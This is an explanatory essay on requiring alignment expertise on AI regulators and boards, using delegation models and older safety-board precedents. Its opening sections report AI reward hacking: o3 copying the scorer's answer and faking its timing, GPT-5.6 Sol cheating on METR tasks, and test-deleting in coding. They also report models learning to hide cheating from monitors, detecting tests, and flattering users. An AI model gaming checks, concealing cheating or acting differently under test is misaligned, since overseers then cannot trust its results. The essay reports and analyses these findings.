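# Requiring Alignment Expertise on the Bodies That Govern AI

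## What alignment expertise is, and how a body can be required to have it

Regulators, scientific advisory panels, government testing institutes and the boards of AI companies now all oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people argue that these bodies should be required to include researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Ministers and chief executives can usually appoint such researchers already, but under a requirement they would have to. Whether that would improve any decision depends on what the researchers know that their colleagues do not, and on what they can do with that knowledge as members.

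### Alignment, by example

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave to OpenAI's model o3. The model had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. METR's scoring code would check the kernel's output against a known correct answer and time the run. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's kernel traced back through the running program to find the answer the scorer had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the clock wait for the chip, so the kernel seemed to take almost no time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

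Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and training strengthens whatever scored well. But the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes this problem in software, where the developer wants a program repaired correctly but the reward comes from passing a set of tests. A model can pass by deleting tests, writing special answers for the inputs the tests use, or quitting early with a signal that means success. Training strengthens those habits just as it would strengthen a real repair.

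The problem is older than chatbots. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to maximise its points in a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, repeatedly catching fire, and scored about 20 per cent higher than human players without needing to finish the race. In another case, using human judges instead of a score did not prevent the problem. People watched video clips and judged whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to sit between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

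METR notes that the boat agent had no concept of a race, whereas o3 could explain what the user wanted and still did something else. On another task, METR added instructions not to cheat, which made almost no difference. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, although METR concedes that this framing probably looked contrived. The rate of cheating varies enormously with the test. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, where the model could read the whole scoring function. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests fail, warns against treating METR's rates as general facts about models.

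Alignment is the research problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are hard to supervise. Other definitions are in use, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of them are incompatible. It adds that scientists do not know what goals, if any, today's models have, so most current work aims only to get their behaviour right.

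Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, go further and identify three separate ideals that are all called "AI alignment". "Task reliability" means that a system competently does the job people give it. "Social judiciousness" means that a system does not worsen trends such as misinformation or discrimination in the setting where people use it. "Takeover avoidance" concerns future systems that pursue harmful ends and resist human control. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in research on this concern, around 2016. These ideals can conflict. People concerned about misinformation tend to favour research that makes models invent fewer facts, but people concerned about takeover may object that this research also makes models more competent, and so more dangerous if their aims are wrong.

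A definition of alignment based on designers' intentions covers task reliability and much of takeover avoidance. It excludes a recommender system that spreads falsehoods while doing exactly what its designers wanted. That is a serious problem, but it calls for a different expert. If a law reserved a seat for "an expert in AI alignment" without defining the term, the seat could go to any of three people who disagree about what the job is.

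### What an alignment researcher knows

Alignment expertise is enough working research knowledge to design a test of whether a model behaves as intended, run it, and judge how far to trust a good result. That judgement is the hard part to learn from outside the field. METR (2026) had to make it in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR rates a model by the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. The model's rating was about 11 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. When METR discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A regulator whose rules tightened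 at, say, 100 hours would have had to decide how to treat cheating before it could apply that threshold.

METR took some comfort from seeing the model misbehave so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse things too. A later model with a much cleaner record could worry METR more, though someone new to the field who compared the two safety reports would naturally prefer the clean one. METR's concern is that training can teach a model to hide its cheating. A developer who notices cheating can set a second model to watch for it and penalise whatever it catches. This discourages cheating, but it also rewards any cheating that the monitor misses. In its 2025 report, METR suggested repairing the scoring code instead, which is harder but does not teach concealment.

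Models can also detect that they are being tested. Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. The model's output identified the situation as a test so often that Apollo concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Even when a model does not detect the test, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on how badly it might behave. OpenAI's tests in April 2025 reportedly missed how far GPT-4o would flatter its users, which in some cases extended to affirming self-harm.

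A good machine-learning engineer would know quite a lot of this. METR observes that telling a clever optimisation from a cheat often takes domain knowledge, and an engineer who writes kernels for a living might recognise o3's submission as a cheat faster than many alignment researchers would. But the engineer may not be in the habit of asking which part of the training produced the behaviour, or what a proposed fix would teach the model next. Engineers can build a capable system without answering either question until something goes wrong.

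Security specialists start from a human attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which deals with unintended failures, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks and so uses different methods. For instance, a simple check on a message will catch accidental corruption, but an intelligent attacker can alter the message and recompute the check. Reward hacking doesn't fit neatly into either field, because nobody intends it, yet the model searches for weaknesses in the scorer much as an intruder would. Security specialists are therefore well placed to help with confining models, monitoring them and attacking their safeguards, but their training covers less about how a model acquires an unwanted tendency.

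A policy lawyer knows how a rule can be obeyed to the letter and defeated in substance, but lacks the technical knowledge to judge whether anyone can do what the rule requires. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, compared such provisions with the research and found no clear method for doing these evaluations comprehensively and reliably. Two years later, Casper and colleagues judged that current tests still could not rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

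Alignment researchers have gaps in their knowledge too. Much of safety depends on what a company does after it discovers a problem, including who hears about it and whether anyone can delay a launch. Knowledge of how to manage this comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, and an alignment researcher may have none of it. Alignment research also doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept.

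### Bodies, routes and powers

A regulator is a public body that can make or enforce binding rules, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft. An advisory panel gives non-binding opinions to a decision-maker. A government testing institute, of which Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known example, examines models and reports what it finds, usually with no power to stop a release. A company board has final authority within its company and can hold back a model or dismiss the chief executive, but its decisions bind nobody outside the company. Many regulators also have a governing board, so the question of who gets a seat arises for regulators as well as companies.

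The most secure way to put alignment expertise on any of these bodies is to reserve a seat, by law or charter, for a person with a stated background. If the seat is empty or filled by someone without that background, the breach is visible. A qualification clause, which states what knowledge or record an appointee must have, is looser, and its effect depends heavily on whether it joins fields with "and" or "or". A clause that asks for expertise in "machine learning, cybersecurity or AI safety" doesn't guarantee any one of the three. A narrower clause might ask for a record of testing whether models behave as intended. That would exclude people who have only worked in related fields, but it would also shrink the pool of candidates, and the wording may become outdated.

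Under mandatory consultation, the experts stay outside the body, but the decision-maker must ask for their advice. Some versions also require the decision-maker to publish reasons for rejecting it. Specialist staff work inside the body every day, but having them depends on its budget and its ability to recruit. Reuel and colleagues cite American figures, published in 2017, in which under 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65 per cent into the private sector. Those figures cover the whole AI field, and alignment researchers are only a fraction of it. Discretionary appointment is the weakest route because it depends on the person making the appointment wanting an expert, and their successor may not.

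This ranking measures how hard it is to remove the expertise, not how much influence the experts have. Experts may vote on the decision, have a formal right to trigger action, such as opening an investigation (the EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts has a right of this type), or only advise. Experts required by any of the routes can have any of these powers, as the invented examples in the table illustrate.

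| Route into the body | A vote | A right to trigger action | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved seat | One of a regulator's seven commissioners must be an alignment researcher | The holder of a reserved place on a company's safety committee can refer any launch to the full board | A minister's council keeps two of its twelve places for alignment researchers |
| Qualification clause | Every commissioner must have five years' research experience in AI | The chief inspector must have published on alignment, and can order a test | Members of an advisory committee must have a record in AI safety |
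| Mandatory consultation | A licence needs the consent of an outside panel as well as the regulator's | The regulator must send safety reports to a panel, whose objection opens an inquiry | The regulator must ask a panel for its opinion, then decides as it likes |
| Specialist staff | The regulator's chief scientist votes on its licensing committee | A staff evaluator can start a formal review by filing a finding | Staff write a briefing before each decision |
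| Discretionary appointment | A minister chooses to put an alignment researcher on a regulator's board | A chief executive names a safety adviser who can demand a board meeting | A minister phones a professor |

A right to trigger action can be worth more than a vote. One commissioner in seven can be outvoted on every decision, while a single inspector with the power to order a test can make it happen. Staff with no formal power may shape more decisions than either, because they write the papers that everyone else reads.

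METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol belongs near the bottom right-hand corner, because METR had the expertise but no power to compel anything. OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information, and tells readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

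### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can explain why an alignment researcher might notice what others miss and when a lone expert will be ignored, but it can't be used to measure either effect. Legal texts specify the route and the power exactly, so they are the best evidence for placing a body in the grid. They don't show whether a suitable person was appointed or whether the other members listened.

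Case histories come closest to showing how expertise, or a lack of it, affects regulation. Reuel and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 groundings. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the crashes, and the software was placed in a low-risk category that spared it closer scrutiny. This is good evidence that regulators need to understand the particular system they are reviewing. It is much weaker evidence for reserving seats for experts, because the agency already employed engineers, and Reuel and colleagues list limited resources and industry pressure among the other causes. The record also over-represents failure, because inquiries follow disasters rather than quiet successes.

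Statistical studies avoid that bias by comparing many boards or agencies at once. But organisations choose their own experts. A bank that appoints a risk specialist may already be more careful than its rivals, or may be responding to a recent scare, and either would distort the comparison. The AI bodies are also too few and too new to study this way, so any statistical evidence has to come from banks, hospitals or public agencies and be applied to AI, where success is harder to measure.

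Direct observation of the new AI bodies can establish who holds which seat and whether anyone has used a given power. It mostly cannot show how the same body would have decided without its experts. Much of the relevant work is also confidential. If an adviser persuades a company to fix a model before release, the public record may show only an uneventful launch.

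## The arguments for and against reserving places for alignment researchers

The case for reserving places starts from the fact that regulators know less about AI models than developers do. A developer knows what went into a model, what went wrong in training and how its engineers responded, whereas a regulator mostly knows what the developer has told it. Agencies usually know more than the elected officials who rely on them for information, and Tai (2013) notes in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* that scholars since Max Weber and James Landis have treated this expertise as a fundamental reason for having agencies. That reason is weaker for an AI regulator that knows less than the firms it oversees.

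### The case for in-house expertise

Requiring companies to disclose information only partly makes up for regulators' lack of AI expertise, because officials still need to know what to ask for and somebody has to check the answers. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, explain why disclosure appeals to regulators who know little about AI. A law can order companies to hand over everything "relevant" or "material", and officials can write it without understanding how anyone builds a language model.

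The American government has struggled to describe even its own AI systems. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of how they used AI. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used it did so. Customs and Border Protection at first declined to classify its facial scanning as AI. Before the order, about thirty Stanford students had needed over a year to compile a similar inventory. An agency that struggles to describe its own software will find it even harder to check a company's account of a model that only the company can fully examine.

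Reuel and colleagues argue that regulators need technical judgement to choose priorities, turn them into verifiable duties, and enforce those duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to notify the European Commission when the computation used to train a model passes a set threshold. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues knew of no way to verify from outside that someone was training a large model. An expert on the regulator's staff could not have supplied one, but could have warned colleagues not to rely on having one. Expertise also deters violations, since companies have more reason to comply when they expect the regulator to notice.

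A regulator without its own experts has to rely on outside ones. Many regulators leave the details to standards bodies, which draw most of their contributors from industry. Reuel and colleagues consider this fairly harmless when companies and the public want the same thing, such as devices that work together. It is riskier when the standard sets how much a developer must spend on safety, because companies are then helping to write their own obligations. This can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests or outlook of a group it should judge independently. Private auditors don't remove the danger, because the government then has to trust that they are independent and accurate, and Guha and colleagues consider both notoriously difficult to ensure.

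These are good arguments for technical expertise, but most of them are not specific to alignment. A competent data manager could have improved the federal inventories. Alignment researchers in particular are needed where a reassuring result can mislead, for instance when training has taught a model to hide its cheating or when a model detects that it is being tested. The arguments also support hiring staff at least as much as reserving seats. Reuel and colleagues call for more expertise inside government and closer work with researchers, and a regulator could do both without changing its board. The additional reason to reserve a seat is that a board may ignore an accurate warning from staff if none of its members understands why it matters.

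### When a biased expert is worth appointing

A simple mathematical model shows the trade-off between an expert's knowledge and an expert's bias. In it, a regulator decides how strict the conditions for releasing an AI model should be. An outcome of zero is what the public wants, a positive outcome means too much caution, and a negative outcome means too little. The outcome is the regulator's policy plus an unknown with mean 0 and variance s². The unknown is positive if the AI model turns out to be safer than expected, because the conditions were then stricter than they needed to be. The loss is the square of the outcome, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

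A regulator with no information does best by setting its policy at 0. The outcome then equals the unknown, and the average loss is s².

Suppose an expert sets the policy instead. She can observe a part of the unknown that accounts for a share r of its variance, but she wants the outcome to be b rather than 0. She chooses a policy that cancels the part she can see and adds b. The outcome is then b plus the part she can't see, so the average loss is b² + (1 − r)s². This is smaller than s² only if b², the square of her bias, is smaller than r·s², the variance she removes.

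Suppose the variance s² is 4. An expert who sees three quarters of the variance and has a bias of 1 reduces the loss from 4 to 1 + 1 = 2. An expert who sees only a quarter of it and has a bias of 1.5 raises the loss to 2.25 + 3 = 5.25, and she would be worth appointing only if s² were above 9. Great uncertainty is therefore a reason to appoint experts only to the extent that they can reduce it.

The formula squares the bias, so its direction makes no difference. An expert who is too cautious by 1.5 does as much damage as one who is too lenient by 1.5. Capture by a research community that overrates a danger can therefore be as harmful as capture by companies that underrate it.

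This model simplifies earlier work on delegation, which Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, trace to Bengt Holmström (1984). Political scientists, including David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, adapted the idea to legislatures and agencies. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, reviews their work and its best-known result, the "ally principle" that a legislature should delegate to the agent whose views are closest to its own. The principle assumes that the agents are otherwise alike, and can fail when some are more capable than others. In the example above, an unbiased expert who sees only a quarter of the variance leaves a loss of 3, while the better-informed expert with a bias of 1 leaves a loss of 2. A minister who asks only whether a candidate shares the government's views could therefore choose the wrong person.

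Models of delegation usually assume that uncertainty is fixed, whatever policy the regulator picks. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, find that many results in the literature depend on this assumption, and surprisingly few on risk aversion. The assumption is doubtful for AI. A regulator that delays a release, or limits it to a few hundred users, reduces its exposure to the unknown without learning anything about the AI model. It gives up some of the model's benefits, but it is less helpless than the uninformed regulator in the example, and so has somewhat less need of an expert.

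### What a biased adviser can convey

The expert in this example controls the policy. Many proposals would only let her advise, in which case the regulator could try to use her knowledge and ignore her bias. She knows the regulator will do this, so if she wants more caution than the public does, she has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The regulator expects exaggeration and discounts what she reports, including her accurate warnings.

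Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information an adviser conveys when her preferences differ from the decision-maker's. In equilibrium, she in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into. Under some further assumptions, the closer their preferences are, the more her advice is worth. If their preferences differ enough, she can convey nothing. As Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) put it, costless, unverifiable advice on a single question works only if the incentive to exaggerate is not too large.

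Applying this to the two experts also requires assuming that all values of the part they can observe are equally likely within its range. For the better-informed expert, that range runs from −3 to 3 on a scale of danger. With a bias of 1, she can send at most two believable messages, one saying that the danger is in the lowest sixth of the range and the other saying that it is higher. A cautious adviser is most informative when she says that a model is unusually safe, because she has the least reason to say that falsely. The expert with a bias of 1.5 can send no believable message, so the regulator learns nothing and its loss stays at 4.

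| Expert | Average loss with no expert | Average loss if she decides | Average loss if she only advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees three quarters of the variance, bias 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Sees one quarter of the variance, bias 1.5 | 4 | 5.25 | 4 |

Moving the good expert from a deciding role to an advisory one loses more than a third of her benefit, while moving the poor expert prevents all of the harm. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) proved a general version of this. He showed that a decision-maker should hand control to an expert, rather than just take advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto over the expert usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

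A real seat falls between these two cases. Its holder cannot set policy alone, but she can question colleagues, and her vote is sometimes decisive. Jo's own model helps explain the influence of staff who only write drafts. In it, a subordinate proposes a policy that the boss can change only by spending time and effort. If their disagreement is small enough, the subordinate gets exactly what he wants. Otherwise, he proposes a policy just close enough to the boss's view to avoid a rewrite.

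Another assumption in the theory of advice, that nobody can check what the adviser says, is often too pessimistic for alignment. A researcher who claims that a model cheats on a test can show her colleagues the transcripts, and another laboratory can sometimes repeat the test. The assumption fits judgements about future models better, because an adviser may have little to show except her opinion.

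### A young field whose experts disagree

How much of the uncertainty a researcher can see depends partly on the state of the field. Guha and colleagues argue that the lack of technical consensus is an obstacle to AI regulation generally. For example, researchers have many ways of explaining why a model made a given prediction, but little agreement on how to measure whether a model is interpretable. Alignment researchers disagree even about what "alignment" means, and other members of a governing body who can't follow the debate may mistake the opinion of one researcher in a reserved seat for the settled view of the field.

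Reuel and colleagues reply that governments have already written rules that depend on the unsettled science, such as the AI Act's duty to evaluate models. Someone at the regulator has to decide whether an evaluation is good enough. Knowing that a test is unreliable is useful even to someone who can't offer a better one.

The delegation model understates this benefit, because its uninformed regulator knows that it is uninformed and so stays at 0. A real regulator may receive a polished safety report and believe it. Suppose it adjusts its policy to a report that is pure noise with a variance of 2. Its average loss rises from 4 to 6, which is worse than the 5.25 it would lose under the poor expert if she recognised the report as worthless. So researchers can still be useful to a regulator when they disagree. Their disagreement is a much better argument against relying on one of them to speak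 for the rest, and it lowers how much bias a regulator should tolerate in return for their knowledge.

### Shared outlook and two kinds of capture

Alignment researchers may also have too much in common. If they share employers, funders and a view of the future, a regulator that appoints four of them could get the same opinion from each. Guha and colleagues observe that people who worry about misalignment often believe AI could threaten humanity's existence. That belief may be correct, but someone who holds it will probably want more caution than the average citizen does.

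Appointing more experts helps with independent biases but not with shared ones. Suppose four experts each see a quarter of the variance, each has a bias of 1.5, and the regulator adopts the average of the policies they recommend. If each is as likely to be too strict as too lenient, independently of the others, their biases partly cancel and the average loss is about 3.6, which is better than having no expert. If all four lean the same way, their biases don't cancel and the loss is 5.25, the same as with one expert. The four would also look more convincing because they would agree.

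Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, give a reason to expect this problem wherever governments want experts. In their model, some officials are "zealots", who care about policy, and others are "slackers", who care only about pay and conditions. Becoming an expert takes effort, and much of what an official learns is of little use in other jobs. The legislature can't reward expertise with money, but it can give experts more discretion over policy. Zealots value that discretion, so they learn the subject and stay, while slackers never acquire the expertise and leave for better-paid work. No equilibrium includes neutral experts, so the legislature can have an expert bureaucracy only if it accepts a politicised one.

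How well this fits alignment is debatable. AI companies pay for much of the same knowledge, so a person could learn it for the salary and bring it to government later. However, Gailmard and Patty show that their results hold as long as some of the expertise loses its value outside government. The pay gap may also strengthen the selection effect, because a researcher who gives up a company salary to work for a regulator probably cares a good deal about what the regulator does.

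The usual defence of reserved places is that the alternatives are biased too. A regulator without independent researchers still needs technical information and will get most of it from developers, who have money at stake. On this view, the choice is between an adviser who is somewhat too cautious and a company that is somewhat too lenient. That is a fair reply if the biases run in opposite directions, but they don't always. Guha and colleagues warn that some AI rules could favour powerful incumbents, and they cite the call for licensing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made to the US Senate in 2023. A cautious researcher might support a strict licensing scheme because it slows everyone down, while a large company supports it because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. A regulator that heard both might take their agreement as evidence that the scheme was sound.

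Many alignment researchers have also worked for the companies that a regulator would oversee, so one appointee can have both financial or employment ties and an outlook absorbed from colleagues. These should be asked about separately because past employment, shares and consulting fees are relatively easy to declare, while an absorbed outlook is harder to detect, and people who have one generally think of it as knowledge. Statistical studies are needed to find out how much such ties change decisions, since theory can't settle this.

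### Other harms and the people affected

The delegation model measures success on a single scale, but AI regulators have to deal with several kinds of harm at once. Guha and colleagues list ten that have prompted calls for regulation, including biased bail decisions, surveillance, lost jobs, environmental costs and catastrophe. Alignment research bears directly on only some of these. It doesn't help much in deciding whether police should use facial recognition, and someone kept in jail by a biased algorithm knows things about it that a laboratory test may not show. Reserving one seat on a board of seven for an alignment researcher also leaves one fewer for others, such as civil-rights lawyers or trade unionists.

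The risk extends to what the board discusses. Guha and colleagues note that governments are inclined to regulate "dread risks", the psychologist Paul Slovic's term for dangers that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. In 2010, an advance in synthetic biology led to a congressional hearing and fears of home-made plagues. A later study by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. Guha and colleagues liken this to a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots gave students without scientific training the names of four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. They found much the same information on Wikipedia. That finding concerns the chatbots of 2023 and doesn't show what later models add. Their argument about remedies is less likely to become outdated. Controls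 on laboratories and suppliers of materials might prevent a plague better than controls on AI models, and a board whose experts all study models may not think of the other kinds.

Reuel and colleagues would accept much of this. They reject "techno-solutionist" approaches, which treat social problems as engineering ones, and ask for legal, political and social expertise alongside the technical kind. They also want civil-society groups to help write technical standards. The argument for one alignment seat doesn't require a second or rule out seats for other people. Whether one kind of expertise displaces another depends on how many seats there are. An advisory panel of sixty can include everyone with a reasonable claim. A commission of five is too small for that, but specialist staff or mandatory consultation would give it alignment expertise without using up a seat.

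The fields also overlap more than the competition for seats suggests. A researcher who can tell whether a model is concealing its behaviour could help establish whether a hiring system discriminates when nobody is testing it. But she would have to see that as part of her job, and a qualification clause that mentions only catastrophic risk would tend to select people who don't.

### Experts without a mandate

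Nobody elects alignment researchers to decide how much risk society should accept, or which of its goals should give way to others. Guha and colleagues describe goals that AI regulation cannot fully meet at the same time. For example, stronger privacy protections can make it harder to detect and reduce discrimination. They advise the federal government not to assume that outside organisations can settle such trade-offs by applying neutral principles. In the delegation model, the public decides which outcome counts as zero, but an expert with a vote can move the outcome towards her own preference, b, while describing the decision as technical.

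Lindsey Gailmard (2023) finds a related problem in American presidents' attempts to control the bureaucracy. Officials may make policies that increasingly reflect their own views, or political appointees may shut them out and make policies that don't reflect their expertise. She argues that the power to appoint and remove people cannot fully solve this, because no president can supervise the whole executive branch.

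Defenders can answer that almost every regulator is unelected. A lawyer or former executive on an AI commission has no more of a mandate than an alignment researcher, and also has her own values. The legislature can also set the goal in law and let the experts judge how to reach it. Reuel and colleagues mention central banks, which rely on economists' analysis to set interest rates. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a central bank with an inflation target can find out within a few years whether it has missed. A law that requires a regulator to keep the risk from AI "acceptable" sets no such target, so the commissioners would have to choose one themselves.

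The objection has more force against requiring expertise than against expertise itself. A reserved seat takes a choice away from someone who answers to voters. If all the available experts know too little or are too biased, a minister with discretion can leave them out, but a minister under a requirement has to appoint one or break the law. Anesi and Seidmann show that, in some versions of the delegation problem, a decision-maker facing a moderately biased agent would rather appoint an amateur.

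That argument assumes that the minister wants what the public wants. A minister who has promised a quick boost from AI investment might prefer not to hear that a new model is unsafe, and could use the same discretion to appoint a non-expert who is unlikely to say so. The public would then benefit from a requirement that the minister would have rejected. The choice between a requirement and discretion therefore depends on whether a legislature is more likely to commit itself to unsuitable experts than a minister is to avoid suitable ones.

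## How older safety regulators were required to include experts

Long before AI, legislatures had to choose between requiring regulators to include experts and leaving the decision to ministers. Four laws show how differently they have written such requirements. Two govern American safety boards: the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which reviews safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The third created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The fourth created Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos.

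| Body | Rule on experts | Rule on independence | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, five members | At least three must have technical qualifications | No more than three from one political party | Find the cause of an accident and recommend changes |
| DNFSB, five members | All five must be respected experts in nuclear safety | No job or significant financial relationship with the Energy Department or its contractors, and no more than three members from one party | Advise the Energy Secretary |
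| PCAOB, five members | Exactly two must be certified public accountants | An accountant may chair the board only after five years out of practice | Inspect and discipline auditors |
| HFEA, size not fixed by the formula | At least one-third, but fewer than half, of the ordinary members must come from medicine, embryo work or its funding | The chair and deputy chair must never have worked in those fields | Grant, refuse and revoke licences |

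### What problem each formula addresses

The NTSB's rule is the loosest. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the president must choose at least three members for their technical qualification, professional standing and demonstrated knowledge in accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors, transportation safety or transportation regulation. Knowledge in any one of these fields is enough, so a lawyer who has spent a career on transport rules could fill one of the technical seats, and a board with no engineers could be lawful. Three members make a quorum, so even when every seat is filled, the board can meet with two generalists and one expert.

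This kind of minimum suits a board whose members the president appoints partly by party affiliation. It limits how many seats can go to political allies who know nothing about accidents, and leaves two for people with other backgrounds. The NTSB can also manage with some generalists because the same law requires it to keep properly staffed offices for aviation, road, rail, pipeline and marine accidents. The board has no regulatory authority, according to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*, so a poor decision by its members doesn't directly bind an airline.

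Congress set a much stricter rule for the DNFSB because the board oversees the government itself. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* describes the Energy Secretary as both operator and regulator of the weapons sites. A board of generalists would have had to rely on the Energy Department to explain its own reactors and plutonium plants, so all five members must be experts. Members also can't have current financial ties, because anyone with the right knowledge has likely worked for the department or one of its contractors. A retired contractor without such ties can serve.

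A president could interpret "respected experts" loosely, so since 2019 the law has required the president to arrange for the National Academy of Sciences, an independent body of elected scientists, to keep a list of qualified people. The list is meant to help the president, who can still nominate someone else.

When Congress created the PCAOB, it worried about having too many experts as well as too few. The board was a response to the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom (NASBA, *New PCAOB Appointments*, 2021), which had discredited the auditors who approved the companies' accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints the board, explained in *James R. Doty, Chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2017) that two members must be certified public accountants and three must not. The accountants can explain how an audit works, but on a full board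 they need the support of at least one outsider to win a vote. The SEC (2025) adds that an accountant can become chair only after five years away from practice.

The rules for the outsiders' seats are strict too. When a vacancy approached in August 2026, the SEC invited applications only from people who had never been certified public accountants (Ervine 2026, *SEC Launches Process to Appoint New PCAOB Board Members*). That excludes a lawyer who qualified as an accountant thirty years ago and never audited anything. The same wording would admit a partner in a London audit firm who had never held the American licence. A licence is easy to check, but it only approximates the outlook that Congress wanted to keep in the minority.

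Britain's formula deals with a moral question as well as a technical one. Montgomery's *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism* describes the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which created the HFEA, as the first attempt in English law at a comprehensive framework for making medical science democratically accountable. Knowing how embryos develop in a dish doesn't qualify embryologists to decide for the public what scientists may do with them. The Act therefore bars doctors, people who have worked with embryos or gametes, and people who have commissioned or funded such research from being chair or deputy chair. If there are twelve members besides the chair and deputy chair, four or five must come from those groups, including at least one doctor and one person who has worked with embryos or gametes.

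Excluding professionals from the chair probably matters more than the exact number of ordinary seats. Under the HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), the chair approves the agenda, appoints committee members and has a casting vote. A quorum is only one-third of the members, so professionals could easily outnumber lay members at a meeting when several lay members are away. If that happens, the standing orders let the chair refuse to allow a vote.

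### Empty seats and dismissals

These rules only help if someone fills the seats. The DNFSB needs three members for a quorum, but its own undated list shows two members and three vacancies. If a president has not nominated anyone within 180 days after a term ends, the president must explain why to a Senate committee. A 2022 amendment also lets the chair keep the board working without a quorum for up to a year. But to open an investigation or make a recommendation, the chair must notify Congress of the missing quorum, wait thirty days and get another member's agreement. With only two members, either can block these actions.

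The strict qualifications may have made the DNFSB's seats harder to fill, but the NTSB has had vacancies under a much looser rule. President Trump dismissed NTSB members Alvin Brown in May 2025 and Todd Inman in March 2026. The White House accused Inman of drinking on the job and harassing staff, which he denies. Such dismissals from independent agencies were extremely unusual before 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026). *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that another departure would leave three members unless a new one arrived before 2 October. Three is the minimum for a quorum, so one member's illness could then stop the board from acting.

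The law was meant to protect the NTSB's members by letting a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the same words could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) quotes the Court as leaving open an exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The NTSB might fit that exception because it only recommends changes, but it might not, because it can issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them.

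The PCAOB's composition rule continued to constrain who could be appointed, though it did not protect individual members from removal. In July 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, fired the PCAOB's chair, as Appel (2025) reported. By the end of January 2026 the SEC had appointed new members to four of the board's five seats, including a former partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young as chairman, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Appoints New PCAOB Chair and Board Members* (2026). Seven months later, the rule still required the SEC to look for someone who had never been an accountant.

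### The reactor committee and its public reports

How much experts can achieve without a vote depends partly on who hears their advice. In 1956 a group of power companies wanted to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor cooled by liquid sodium, on Lake Erie near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed reactors, asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards for an opinion. The committee replied that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit two months later and did not publish the committee's letter. Congress learned of the advice from a dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray.

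Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into the Atomic Energy Act. The commission had to send it every application to build or operate a power reactor, and the committee's report had to go on the public record, except for classified material. The law allowed up to fifteen members but set no qualifications for them and gave them no veto. This is the mandatory consultation described earlier, with publication added so that a regulator who rejects the advice has to do so in public.

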